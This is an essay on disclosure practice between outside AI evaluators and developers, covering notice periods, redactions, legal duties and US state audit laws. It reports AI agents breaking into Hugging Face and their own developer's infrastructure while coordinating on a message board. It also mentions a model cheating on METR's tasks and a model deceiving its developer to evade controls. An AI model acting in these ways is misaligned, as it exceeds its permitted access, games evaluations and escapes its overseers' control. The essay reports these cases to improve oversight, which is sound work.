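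Volkswagen went further and got a court order. Flavio Garcia and two other academics had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key, and planned to publish a paper that included the chip's secret algorithm. Communications of the ACM reports that they told the chip's maker, EM, in November 2012, and gives six months as the usual time for a hardware company to fix a flaw. Dark Reading's *How To Hack A Porsche Research Muffled* reports, citing Garcia's former university, that the researchers allowed nine.

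Volkswagen, which used the chip in millions of cars, learned of the planned paper on 23 May 2013. It asked the academics to leave out the codes, and they declined. The High Court then granted an interim injunction, temporarily stopping them from publishing the paper, according to ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists*.

Volkswagen argued that publication would help thieves steal cars. The researchers called this overblown and said an order blocking publication would interfere with legitimate academic work. The judge sympathised with their rights but had to weigh them against the risk, according to IOL's *VW blocks academics car hack paper*.

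The risk was real, but the algorithm wasn't very secret. IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) points out that a device on open sale had contained it since 2009, and that the court accepted that criminals sometimes used such devices. It asks why the owners of the secret had taken so long to enforce their rights. It also relays a worry that foreign academics will avoid British partners if working with them risks a High Court injunction. Volkswagen could sue in Britain because Garcia had moved there from the Netherlands three months before the company learned of the paper.

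The two sides also disagree about whether the notice was adequate, and both have a point. The chip maker had nine months' notice, but York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* notes that the researchers did not tell Volkswagen until shortly before the conference. An evaluator that finds a flaw in an AI model could make the same mistake by warning the developer but forgetting the companies that have built products on the model.

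Earlier notice would also have given Volkswagen longer to go to court. The academics might have protected themselves better by cutting the algorithm from the paper, but they may have thought the paper was worth little without it. An AI evaluator is usually in an easier position, because it can publish a failure rate without the wording of its requests. A developer that asked a judge to suppress a failure rate alone would find it much harder to argue that it was protecting the public. It would have a better case if the evaluator had signed a contract that made the rate confidential.

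### Who saw whose report in August 2026

If the company and the evaluator publish on the same day, neither can present its account first. But if only one of them has read the other's report beforehand, that one still has an advantage.

This happened with the investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the work by METR and Redwood Research would inform its own technical report, and that the investigators would publish separately. Both reports came out on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

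OpenAI, by contrast, received at least four versions of the investigators' report between 7 and 21 August. It could redact any non-public information, with a statement at the top of the report on whether the removals mattered. It also gave other feedback, and in response the investigators corrected errors and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They stand by their conclusions, but say that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

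OpenAI could therefore write its account knowing what the investigators would stress and what they had missed. The investigators couldn't correct anything OpenAI wrote about the incident, or about them, until it was public.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI shaped its report to weaken the impact of the investigators' report. A company that has just had a serious incident ought to use what outsiders find, and some of the exchange between them clearly improved the evidence. On 7 August, the investigators warned that their roughly 285 transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and collected a much fuller set. The final report is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators believe capture just over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board that week.

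OpenAI also did not scoop the investigators the way Facebook scooped the newspapers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, three weeks before the investigators' report. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they had started a week before that talk. But OpenAI had copied the board's contents on 20 July, before they arrived, so it was disclosing its own information, and the public learned about the board sooner.

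The more serious problem is that readers may think the outside investigators checked more than they did. OpenAI's report covers events from May onwards, but nearly all of the investigators' data came from one week in July. OpenAI writes that it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. In the next sentence, it writes that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis. Confirming OpenAI's claims was outside METR and Redwood's agreed scope, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that they had validated the report too.

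In an article in The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident. He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important. The public has only OpenAI's account of that break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had supported publishing the outside report and would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

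Two working days before release, OpenAI could send evaluators every passage that describes or relies on their work, and correct what they say is wrong. It could also state beside those passages which of its claims nobody outside the company has checked. This would have helped more than showing the investigators the whole draft. They had six days on site and could hardly have checked it all, and readers might have taken their silence for agreement.

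### One working day's notice

Facebook's shares fell 6.8% on the Monday after the Cambridge Analytica stories, their biggest drop in four years. Criticism from politicians also contributed to the fall. Anyone who knew on the Friday morning that the stories were coming could have sold before the market closed and avoided a loss of $68,000 on $1 million of shares. Bloomberg doesn't report that anybody did this.

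Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts, regularly face this problem. A downgrade can move prices within minutes, but the agency has to tell the company first in case the downgrade contains a mistake.

European Union rules require a rating agency to inform the rated company during the company's working hours, at least a full working day before publication (EUR-Lex, 2024). The notice must include the principal grounds for the rating so that the company can point out factual errors. An earlier version of the rules required only 12 hours' notice, so an agency could have notified the company at eight in the evening and published at eight the next morning, leaving the company's staff almost no working time to spot mistakes.

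The notice gives the company no power to change or delay the rating. If the agency amends the rating after showing it to the company, it must disclose this in the published rating. Until publication, the rating counts as inside information, and only people the company has named for that purpose may see it. The agency must publish ratings of governments after the markets close and at least an hour before they reopen.

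The rules also cover ratings the company did not request. The agency has to mark these in a different colour and state whether the company took part and whether the agency had access to the company's accounts and internal documents. An evaluator who tests an AI system uninvited could give readers the same information in two sentences.

The reasons for these rules apply to some AI developers too. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded. If an evaluator finds a flaw that might force one of them to withdraw its main model, every employee who reads the draft knows something that investors don't. Circulating the draft for three weeks among engineers, lawyers and press officers gives many people the chance to trade on that information or pass it to someone else who will.

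A developer that is preparing to list its shares has a further reason to want to control the timing. Suppose it learns on Monday that a damaging report will appear on Friday, and it sells shares to the public on Wednesday. The buyers will have paid for shares in a company whose product is less safe than they thought. The developer may have to tell them what it knows, so it has a strong incentive to get the evaluator to wait until after the sale. An evaluator can more easily refuse such a request if it gives every company the same short notice and has said so in advance.

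One working day is too short for some uses of notice, however. An engineer can't check 60 trials against the server records in an afternoon. The evaluator could send technical details such as the dates, account type and model version weeks earlier, and hold back the results until the last full working day. This resembles the rule that lets a share analyst check facts with a company without revealing the rating.

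Withholding or shortening advance notice to prevent insider trading won't work for a dangerous flaw, because the developer needs the results to start a repair. The evaluator should instead limit who sees the finding early. It can ask the developer for a list of those people and a promise that none of them will trade before publication. The evaluator's own staff should make the same promise.

The evaluator also has to be careful with a public notice that it has reported a weakness, even one without details. The EU's credit rating rules cover rating outlooks, which indicate where a rating may be heading, because outlooks can affect markets much as ratings do, according to the 2013 amendment on EUR-Lex. A notice that names a publicly traded developer could have a similar effect, so the evaluator should post it outside trading hours.

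### When to shorten notice or give none

The usual argument for asking the subject to comment before publication is that the subject may know something the author doesn't. To withhold notice, the author needs a specific reason, beyond the prospect of an angry letter, to think that a warning would do more harm than publishing without the subject's answer.

**A confidential source.** Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica contractor, gave the newspapers much of their story. His lawyer said that when Facebook learned of the coming articles, it "privately welcomed" his help and then publicly suspended his account, CBS News reported. Facebook said Wylie had received some of the harvested data, so it may simply have been enforcing its rules. It later announced that he was the one person who had not agreed to an audit, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the aim was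 to make people doubt his information. A confidential source could face similar treatment without having chosen, as Wylie did, to speak under their own name.

Suppose an engineer gives an evaluator, in confidence, an internal memo showing that the developer knew about the failures in July. If only four people received the memo, quoting it in a letter to the developer would come close to identifying her. The evaluator can instead ask, "Did your own tests find this failure before release?" That question would occur to anyone, so it doesn't point to the memo.

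But if the developer answers no, it would be unfair for the evaluator to accuse it of lying based on the memo alone. A later test may have shown that the memo was wrong, and the developer can't explain a document that it doesn't know the evaluator has. The evaluator should look for a second piece of evidence that it can show, and drop the accusation if there is none. The source's safety is a good reason to disclose less in the letter, but it rarely justifies sending no letter about the 18 failures, which the evaluator found by itself.

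**Destruction of evidence.** A dishonest company that learns of a report may delete the records that would prove it. Withholding notice helps only if somebody secures those records before publication, because publication warns the company just as effectively.

The evaluator should therefore save everything it can before it notifies the developer. It can deposit dated copies of its transcripts with a lawyer or another institution. It should also finish any test that needs the current version of the chatbot, because an honest repair can destroy evidence too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had done most of the damage. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not question the model.

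When only the company holds the relevant records, the evaluator needs help from someone with legal powers. On the Monday after the newspaper stories about Cambridge Analytica, Facebook's auditors were already at the firm's London office. They had to pause their work while the British data regulator sought a warrant to investigate there itself. Nobody had shown that the auditors would tamper with anything, but a regulator that learns of a case from the newspapers may arrive after the company's own people.

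If people are being hurt now, the evaluator may not be able to wait three weeks for an answer. The best reason to give notice anyway is that the developer can usually stop the harm faster than anyone else. It can switch off a feature within minutes, while a public warning reaches only some of the people at risk and may also reach attackers. This argues for telephoning the developer and setting a deadline measured in hours.

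OpenAI's handling of the break-in shows that such a timetable is possible, at least once a company has recognised the problem. By its own account, it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, then identified the likely link to Hugging Face and informed that company on the 20th. It told the public on the 21st. An evaluator could act as quickly by limiting its first warning to what it is sure of and what users should stop doing. It could leave its reasons and any criticism of the company for the full report, after the developer has had a proper chance to reply.

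An evaluator might reasonably withhold advance notice from a company that has tried to stop accurate work with claims it couldn't support. A company that has already gone to court over one report will probably use notice of the next to do so again. The newspaper in the Mosley case gave no notice, at least mainly to avoid an injunction.

It shouldn't treat every legal challenge that way. A judge agreed with Volkswagen, at least temporarily, and a company that wins a hearing doesn't lose its right to answer new allegations. An author who stops asking for comment also loses the company's corrections and some protection if the company sues for libel.

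Allowing two working days for a response instead of ten avoids most of the danger. The evaluator can also have a lawyer read the report before giving notice, and send the allegations without the draft. It can share the findings with partners too. The Observer shared its story with Channel 4 News and The New York Times, so an English court order against the Observer alone might not have kept the story from the public.

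In all of these cases, the evaluator can tell a regulator before it tells the company, and it shouldn't assume that the regulator already knows. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but only once the model is on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI had never released.

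A regulator may also be slow, or lack the power to act. In August 2026, 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had made the incident public weeks earlier, so their response is little evidence of how they would treat a private tip. An evaluator that notifies a regulator should still set its own publication date and tell the regulator the date.

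## What an AI developer should do with a report it receives early

An evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw may have no better contact at the developer than the press office. If nobody there knows what to do with the report, the developer can lose a week of a six-week notice period before an engineer reads it. The developer should decide in advance who handles such reports and what they do first.

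### The first two days

The developer should acknowledge the report within one working day, name one person as the evaluator's contact and confirm when it will reply. The acknowledgement needn't concede anything. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether the company is working on the problem or has missed the report, and may reasonably prepare to publish without an answer. Staying silent also doesn't extend the notice period, which has already started.

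The contact should then keep a list of everyone who sees the findings. The engineers need the exact requests that got past the safeguard, but the press officer needs only a summary. A short list makes the dangerous details less likely to leak. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, it also limits how many people could trade on the news.

The developer shouldn't use this list to silence its staff. Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer of the most powerful models may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the developer asks people on the list to keep the draft confidential, it should tell them about this exception.

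Preserving the records is urgent because companies often delete them automatically. If the invented developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the records of the evaluator's first session, on 3 August, will disappear on 2 September, three weeks before the report comes out. The developer should save the records of all 60 sessions. It should also keep a copy of the model and the filter settings as they were that week, because in fixing the problem it may otherwise destroy the only system on which anyone could check the finding.

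### Reproducing the finding

Engineers who didn't build the safeguard should try to reproduce the failures, because the engineers who built it have a reason to hope the attempt fails. The testers should start with the saved version. If they test the current one and the chatbot refuses everything, they won't know whether the evaluator was wrong or somebody has changed the filter since.

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so one failed attempt to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it. If a request gets past the safeguard 40% of the time, a single retry has a 60% chance of ending in a refusal, but five retries have a 92% chance of getting past it at least once. If the engineers rerun all 60 requests and count 12 failures where the evaluator counted 18, the lower count doesn't show that the evaluator's figure was wrong, because a gap at least that large would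 appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

The Frontier Model Forum lists other reasons why a repeated test may give a different result, including small variations in the wording of a request and settings such as temperature. The engineers should check for such differences before they conclude anything. They should also check all 60 sessions, because looking only at the 18 failures leads to one-sided corrections.

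The developer can separately search customers' sessions to see whether anyone has already used the weakness. A flaw that people are exploiting needs a repair within days. Because the search raises privacy questions, the developer should limit it to requests of the same kind and to a few authorised staff.

The people who decide on deployment should hear about the finding before this work is complete. Only they can switch off a feature or postpone a launch, and if the flaw is real, customers remain exposed while engineers spend a week reproducing it. A one-page note is enough at this stage, covering what the evaluator reports, what the engineers have confirmed so far, and what the options are. The decision-makers should record their choice and their reasons, even if they choose to do nothing.

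The board and executives should later read the complete report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving them the full, unredacted version of an audit even when the public gets a summary. A director who sees only the product team's summary may not learn that the evaluator considered the problem serious.

### Sorting the comments

By the end of the first week, engineers, security staff and lawyers will all have comments on the findings. The contact should sort these comments into four categories before sending any, because the evaluator has to treat each category differently.

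| Type of comment | Example | What the developer should send with it | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ten trials allowed several attempts, not one | Server records for all 60 sessions | Corrects the text if the records support the claim |
| Confidentiality | A paragraph explains how the filter works | The exact sentence, what a rival would learn from it, and a vaguer alternative | Removes or rewords the passage, and tells readers that it did |
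| Danger | The draft quotes requests that still work | An account of who could misuse them, and for how long | Withholds them, at least until the repair |
| Disagreement | The word "serious" is too strong | Its argument, in a form the evaluator can print | Prints the argument and decides about the word itself |

Any comment that doesn't clearly fit the first three categories belongs in the fourth. If a developer presents its disagreements as corrections, the evaluator will soon distrust its real corrections too.

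Some disagreements that sound technical are about the choice of method. For example, the developer might argue that the evaluator gave its imaginary attacker too much time and money. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns more generally that an excessive budget can make a weakness look more likely or severe than it is. The developer's argument may be a good one, but it depends on a judgement about how many attempts a real attacker would make. It doesn't dispute the number of attempts the evaluator made, which is a fact.

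The developer should reply by the deadline even if it hasn't finished. It can, for example, answer four of five questions and give a date for the fifth. If it needs more time, it should ask as soon as it knows, and say which question is causing the delay. Asking for another month an hour before the deadline looks like stalling, and sometimes is.

The developer should publish a response with the report or soon after. Customers mainly want to know what the developer will change and when, so the response should list the recommendations the developer accepts, with a date and a responsible person for each, and explain why it rejects the others. It should also correct any earlier claim that the finding has disproved. In the invented case, the developer would have to delete "reliably refuses" from its website. A statement such as "We welcome independent research and take safety seriously" contains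 no commitment that anyone could check later.

### Who should not control the reply

The manager who approved the safeguard for release shouldn't decide what the developer says about its failure, because an honest answer may damage her career. The developer still needs her evidence, since she knows more about the approval than anyone else. The head of a product whose launch depends on the model shouldn't decide either.

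A press officer's job is to protect the company's reputation, and the quickest way to do that is often to make the reply vaguer. Press officers can help by telling an engineer that customers won't understand a sentence, but they shouldn't be able to replace "we found the same failures" with "we are reviewing the findings". At OpenAI, the communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave that team power over an outsider's text as well as the company's own.

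A senior person responsible for safety should be in charge of the developer's reply. Their pay shouldn't depend on the launch, and they should be able to go directly to the board. If a small developer has nobody like that, a board member or a paid outside adviser could do it. Everyone else can propose changes, but anyone who wants to remove a factual statement should give a reason in writing. If the chief executive overrules the person in charge, the board should see both versions of the reply.

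### Legal caution and candour

A court or regulator may later read whatever the developer writes to the evaluator. Lawyers therefore tend to advise saying very little. This advice has some merit, because a careless sentence in the first week could cause the company to lose a lawsuit two years later.

Suppose the evaluator asks whether the developer's own tests found the failure before release. They did in July, when 4 of 50 similar requests got through and the release team judged the answers too incomplete to matter. A lawyer proposes the reply "We test our models extensively before release". This is true, but it doesn't answer the question, and it could lead the reader to assume that the tests found nothing.

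The lawyer can reasonably object to a sentence such as "we were negligent", because it is a legal conclusion the company doesn't need to offer. But the July figures are facts, and if the case goes to court, the other side will probably obtain the test records. The evasive answer will then look worse than the failures. The developer should give the figures and explain why it released the model anyway.

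The developer can hold some information until its lawyers have reviewed it, such as an estimate of the company's liability, but not information that would help somebody avoid harm. If customers should stop using a feature, the developer needs to tell them immediately, even if a plaintiff might later use the warning against it.

Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to delay a repair. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a product was defective. The rule doesn't protect an email in which the developer admits it had known about the defect for a month, so the developer has a good reason to start the repair the day it receives the report.

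Lawyers may also want to run the technical investigation themselves so that legal privilege covers it. Privilege usually protects communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts, but a nervous company may treat everything in the file as secret. Its engineers then can't send the evaluator the records that would correct an error. It's better to reproduce the finding as an ordinary engineering project and let the lawyers write a separate analysis.

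Saying too little also has legal risks. The Illinois Act prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has read an evaluator's findings and then repeats that its safeguard "reliably refuses" would struggle to rely on that exemption.

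An outside report can also trigger a legal reporting deadline. Under the same Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An embargo with the evaluator doesn't suspend either deadline.

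Few external findings will meet the definition, however, because most of its categories require actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An embedded evaluator could well find such deception. The chatbot's 18 test failures would not count on their own.

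### Warning other people before publication

The flaw may also endanger other people who can do something about it. Companies that build products on the chatbot's model may use their own filters, in which case repairing the developer's filter won't protect their customers. If the same requests work on rival chatbots, those developers need to know too. Where the flaw has already caused damage, the victim should hear first, as Hugging Face did the day after OpenAI detected suspicious activity in July 2026.

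The developer should send these warnings early enough for the recipients to act before the report is published. Each recipient needs to know what to block or switch off, but most don't need the wording of the requests. The developer should tell the evaluator whom it plans to warn, because the evaluator may already have contacted some of them and will want to know if the finding is about to spread. If people could be hurt that day, an hour's notice to the evaluator is enough.

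Each warning should mention that an outside evaluator found the problem and when it intends to publish.

The Illinois Act requires reports to public authorities but doesn't require a developer to warn business customers or competitors. A contract or the general law on dangerous products might. Otherwise the duty to warn is mainly ethical, and it arises because the developer knows who uses its model and the evaluator usually doesn't.

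The developer should also warn any employee whom the report criticises by name. It should release her from any confidentiality agreement that would stop her from responding, and let her respond without review by its lawyers.

### Commissioned, access and uninvited reports

The procedure changes somewhat with the way the report came about, mostly because the developer has different powers and temptations in each case.

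| Step | Commissioned report | Access report | Uninvited report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the dates | In the contract, before testing | In the contract, before testing | The evaluator sets them; the developer can ask for more time |
| Limit who sees it | Add the board, which should get the full text | Warn staff whom the evaluator interviewed not to discuss it | Circulate the letter, and don't demand the draft |
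| Reproduce it | Use the evaluator's code and data | Rerun the tests with the evaluator present | Find the sessions from the dates and account type |
| Ask for removals | Secrets and dangerous details | Secrets learned through the access, and dangerous details | Mostly dangerous details |
| Publish a response | With the report, which the developer should promise to release whatever the result | Beside the evaluator's report | Even if the report seems unfair |

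A developer that pays for a report may be able to withhold it if the findings are bad. It can rule this out by announcing the assessment at the start and promising to publish the result. The promise is much easier to make before the developer knows what the evaluator has found.

A developer that receives an access report often holds evidence that the evaluator asked for and never got. If the evaluator complains about this in the draft, the developer should consider supplying the evidence before objecting to the complaint. For example, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood two further visits in August 2026.

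An uninvited tester can look like an attacker. The evaluator in the invented example sent dozens of dangerous requests from one paid account in five days, and an automatic system might well close such an account. The developer should keep it open, under observation if necessary, so that the evaluator can test the repair. It should use the logs only to check the finding, not to search the tester's unrelated conversations for something embarrassing. A researcher who learns that the company used the logs for anything else won't give notice again.

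Asking for confidentiality makes little sense when the evaluator saw only what any customer could see, because the developer can't plausibly call its chatbot's answers a trade secret. If the evaluator has a leaked document, the developer may have a secret to protect. It should then identify the sentences it wants kept confidential, without demanding to know who leaked the document.

### The invented case, day by day

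The evaluator finished testing on 7 August and gave the developer 45 days' notice from 10 August. In this version of the case, the evaluator also sent the draft description of its methods with its letter.

| Date | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Acknowledges the letter, names a contact, and saves the logs, model and filter settings | Sends the findings and sets the dates |
| 11 August | Confirms the flaw and briefs the head of deployment | |
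| 12 August | Blocks the whole subject temporarily and warns three companies that use the model with their own filters | Learns of the block from the developer |
| 17 August | | Announces that it has reported a weakness, without details |
| 21 August | Sends its reply, ahead of the deadline at noon on the 24th | |
| 28 August | | Accepts one correction and refuses one request |
| 15 September | Installs a new filter and lifts the block | Begins a retest |
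| 18 September | | Reports 2 failures in 60 new requests |
| 22 September | Sends the evaluator every passage of its response that describes the evaluator's work | Corrects one of those passages |
| 24 September | Publishes its response | Publishes the report |
| 17 December | Reports on its progress | |

The developer makes the urgent repair first because its engineers find on 11 August that one of the requests produces complete instructions on almost every attempt. They can't build a good filter overnight, so the head of deployment makes the chatbot refuse the whole subject. This also stops it from helping chemistry teachers, some of whom complain, but the developer accepts this for nearly five weeks.

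The correction removes two faulty batches of ten trials each, one with repeated attempts and one run through a school account. That leaves 12 failures in 40 trials, so the failure rate is still 30%. But the developer can no longer complain that the figure is inaccurate, and the evaluator has good reason to take its other comments seriously.

The evaluator keeps the ten trials with repeated attempts but reports them separately, as six failures in ten, because a determined attacker would also try more than once.

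The developer also asks the evaluator to remove the wording of the requests and the failure rate. It says both are dangerous, and that the failure rate will attract attackers. The evaluator agrees to remove the wording but keeps the failure rate, because the number alone doesn't help anyone get past the safeguard. The developer prints its objection in its own response and doesn't press the evaluator further.

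By 24 September the safeguard is much better, but the developer shouldn't call it fixed, because 2 failures in 60 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 11.5% for the true failure rate. In its response, the developer therefore gives both failure rates, promises to run the new test before every release, and admits that the July tests had found a milder form of the problem. It also says it will report on 17 December whether it has kept these promises.

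### What developers have published

A procedure like this is missing from the two documents where one would most expect it. OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, mainly covers how evaluators should design and report their tests. OpenAI wants each report to make clear whether it measures what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds up or how several models compare. A report on a safeguard should describe how the safeguard was configured, the method of attack and the effort the evaluator allowed.

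The playbook also asks evaluators to check for problems that could distort a score, such as a model cheating, refusing the task or having seen the answers in training. OpenAI illustrates this with METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR's reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating.

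A developer's engineers could use this advice as a checklist when they try to reproduce a finding. But an uninvited evaluator can't describe a safeguard's configuration if only the company knows it. A developer that cites the playbook against a report lacking those details should first supply them.

OpenAI makes some commitments in the playbook, such as giving evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and access to the models' reasoning where they need it. None of them covers what happens after the evaluator has a result. The playbook sets no deadline for OpenAI's comments and doesn't address who may review a draft or whether OpenAI will respond in public. The only limit it places on the details that reports should include is "any security or confidentiality concerns", which it doesn't define.

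The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments comes a little closer. For reviews of a company's whole safety argument, it recommends repeated feedback between reviewers and developers, and it describes good assessments as producing recommendations that developers can act on. But it doesn't recommend that developers say whether they acted on them. It leaves "protocols for sharing findings" to future work, and describes the practices of the Forum's members without prescribing standards.

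OpenAI has sometimes done more than either document calls for. In the gpt-oss review, for example, it told METR which of the 17 recommendations it had adopted. This was voluntary, so an evaluator can't hold the company to doing the same in the next review.

A common procedure could come from the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. The announcement doesn't mention how companies should handle findings, but assessors could easily check whether a company replied by a deadline and made its response public.

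### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate outside audits of AI developers, but the rules mostly concern the auditor and the finished report.

| Law or code | Status | Date of effect | Rule on outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have one every year |
| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | None required |
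| New York RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | None required |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | 1 January 2027; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state will designate qualified auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Sets what certain audit reports must contain |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Published in July 2025 | Signatories agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions |

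Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists its general effective date as 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the act the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

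The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that qualifies later gets 90 days before the duty begins. A developer under this duty may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the result.

The Act gives these developers a form of advance access, because the auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has up to 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, but it may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

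The law is stronger here than several contracts evaluators signed in 2026, because it requires both publication and an explanation. But it doesn't explicitly give the auditor the right to tell readers whether the redacted passages mattered. The developer also sends the state a redacted copy, and can apply the same redactions when the state asks for access to the report. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see the full text in some cases.

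The Act has no rules on drafts, so it neither guarantees nor forbids comments from the developer before the auditor signs the report. It also doesn't require the developer to answer the auditor's criticisms publicly, although the report must explain any material departure from the Act's requirements and recommend improvements where applicable. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. A safeguard that fails 30% of the time might therefore not appear in the report if the framework set no higher standard.

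California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither this law nor New York's requires independent audits.

Two more Californian laws followed on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework, and under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation.

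The agency must consider whether an applicant reaches its conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. A contract that let the company approve those conclusions would presumably fail that test. It is less clear whether a right to block publication would fail, because the auditor could still reach its own conclusions in private. SB 813 also makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. A developer could therefore cite its audit in its defence, and the other side would want to know what the developer did about the auditor's criticisms.

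*AB 1405*, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), will require auditors to register before they check a company's controls for compliance with state law. The auditor must give the company a report with the results, the evidence behind them, any important gaps in the auditor's access and, where appropriate, suggested remedies. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, and it has no rules on redactions or the company's reply. It probably doesn't cover the invented evaluator, which tested a chatbot's answers rather than the developer's compliance with any law.

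A national law is still only a proposal. OpenAI has called for a lasting federal framework, and Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the state judged the two equivalent. The federal law would need to require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. It could go further by requiring developers to respond publicly to the auditor's main criticisms by a fixed date.
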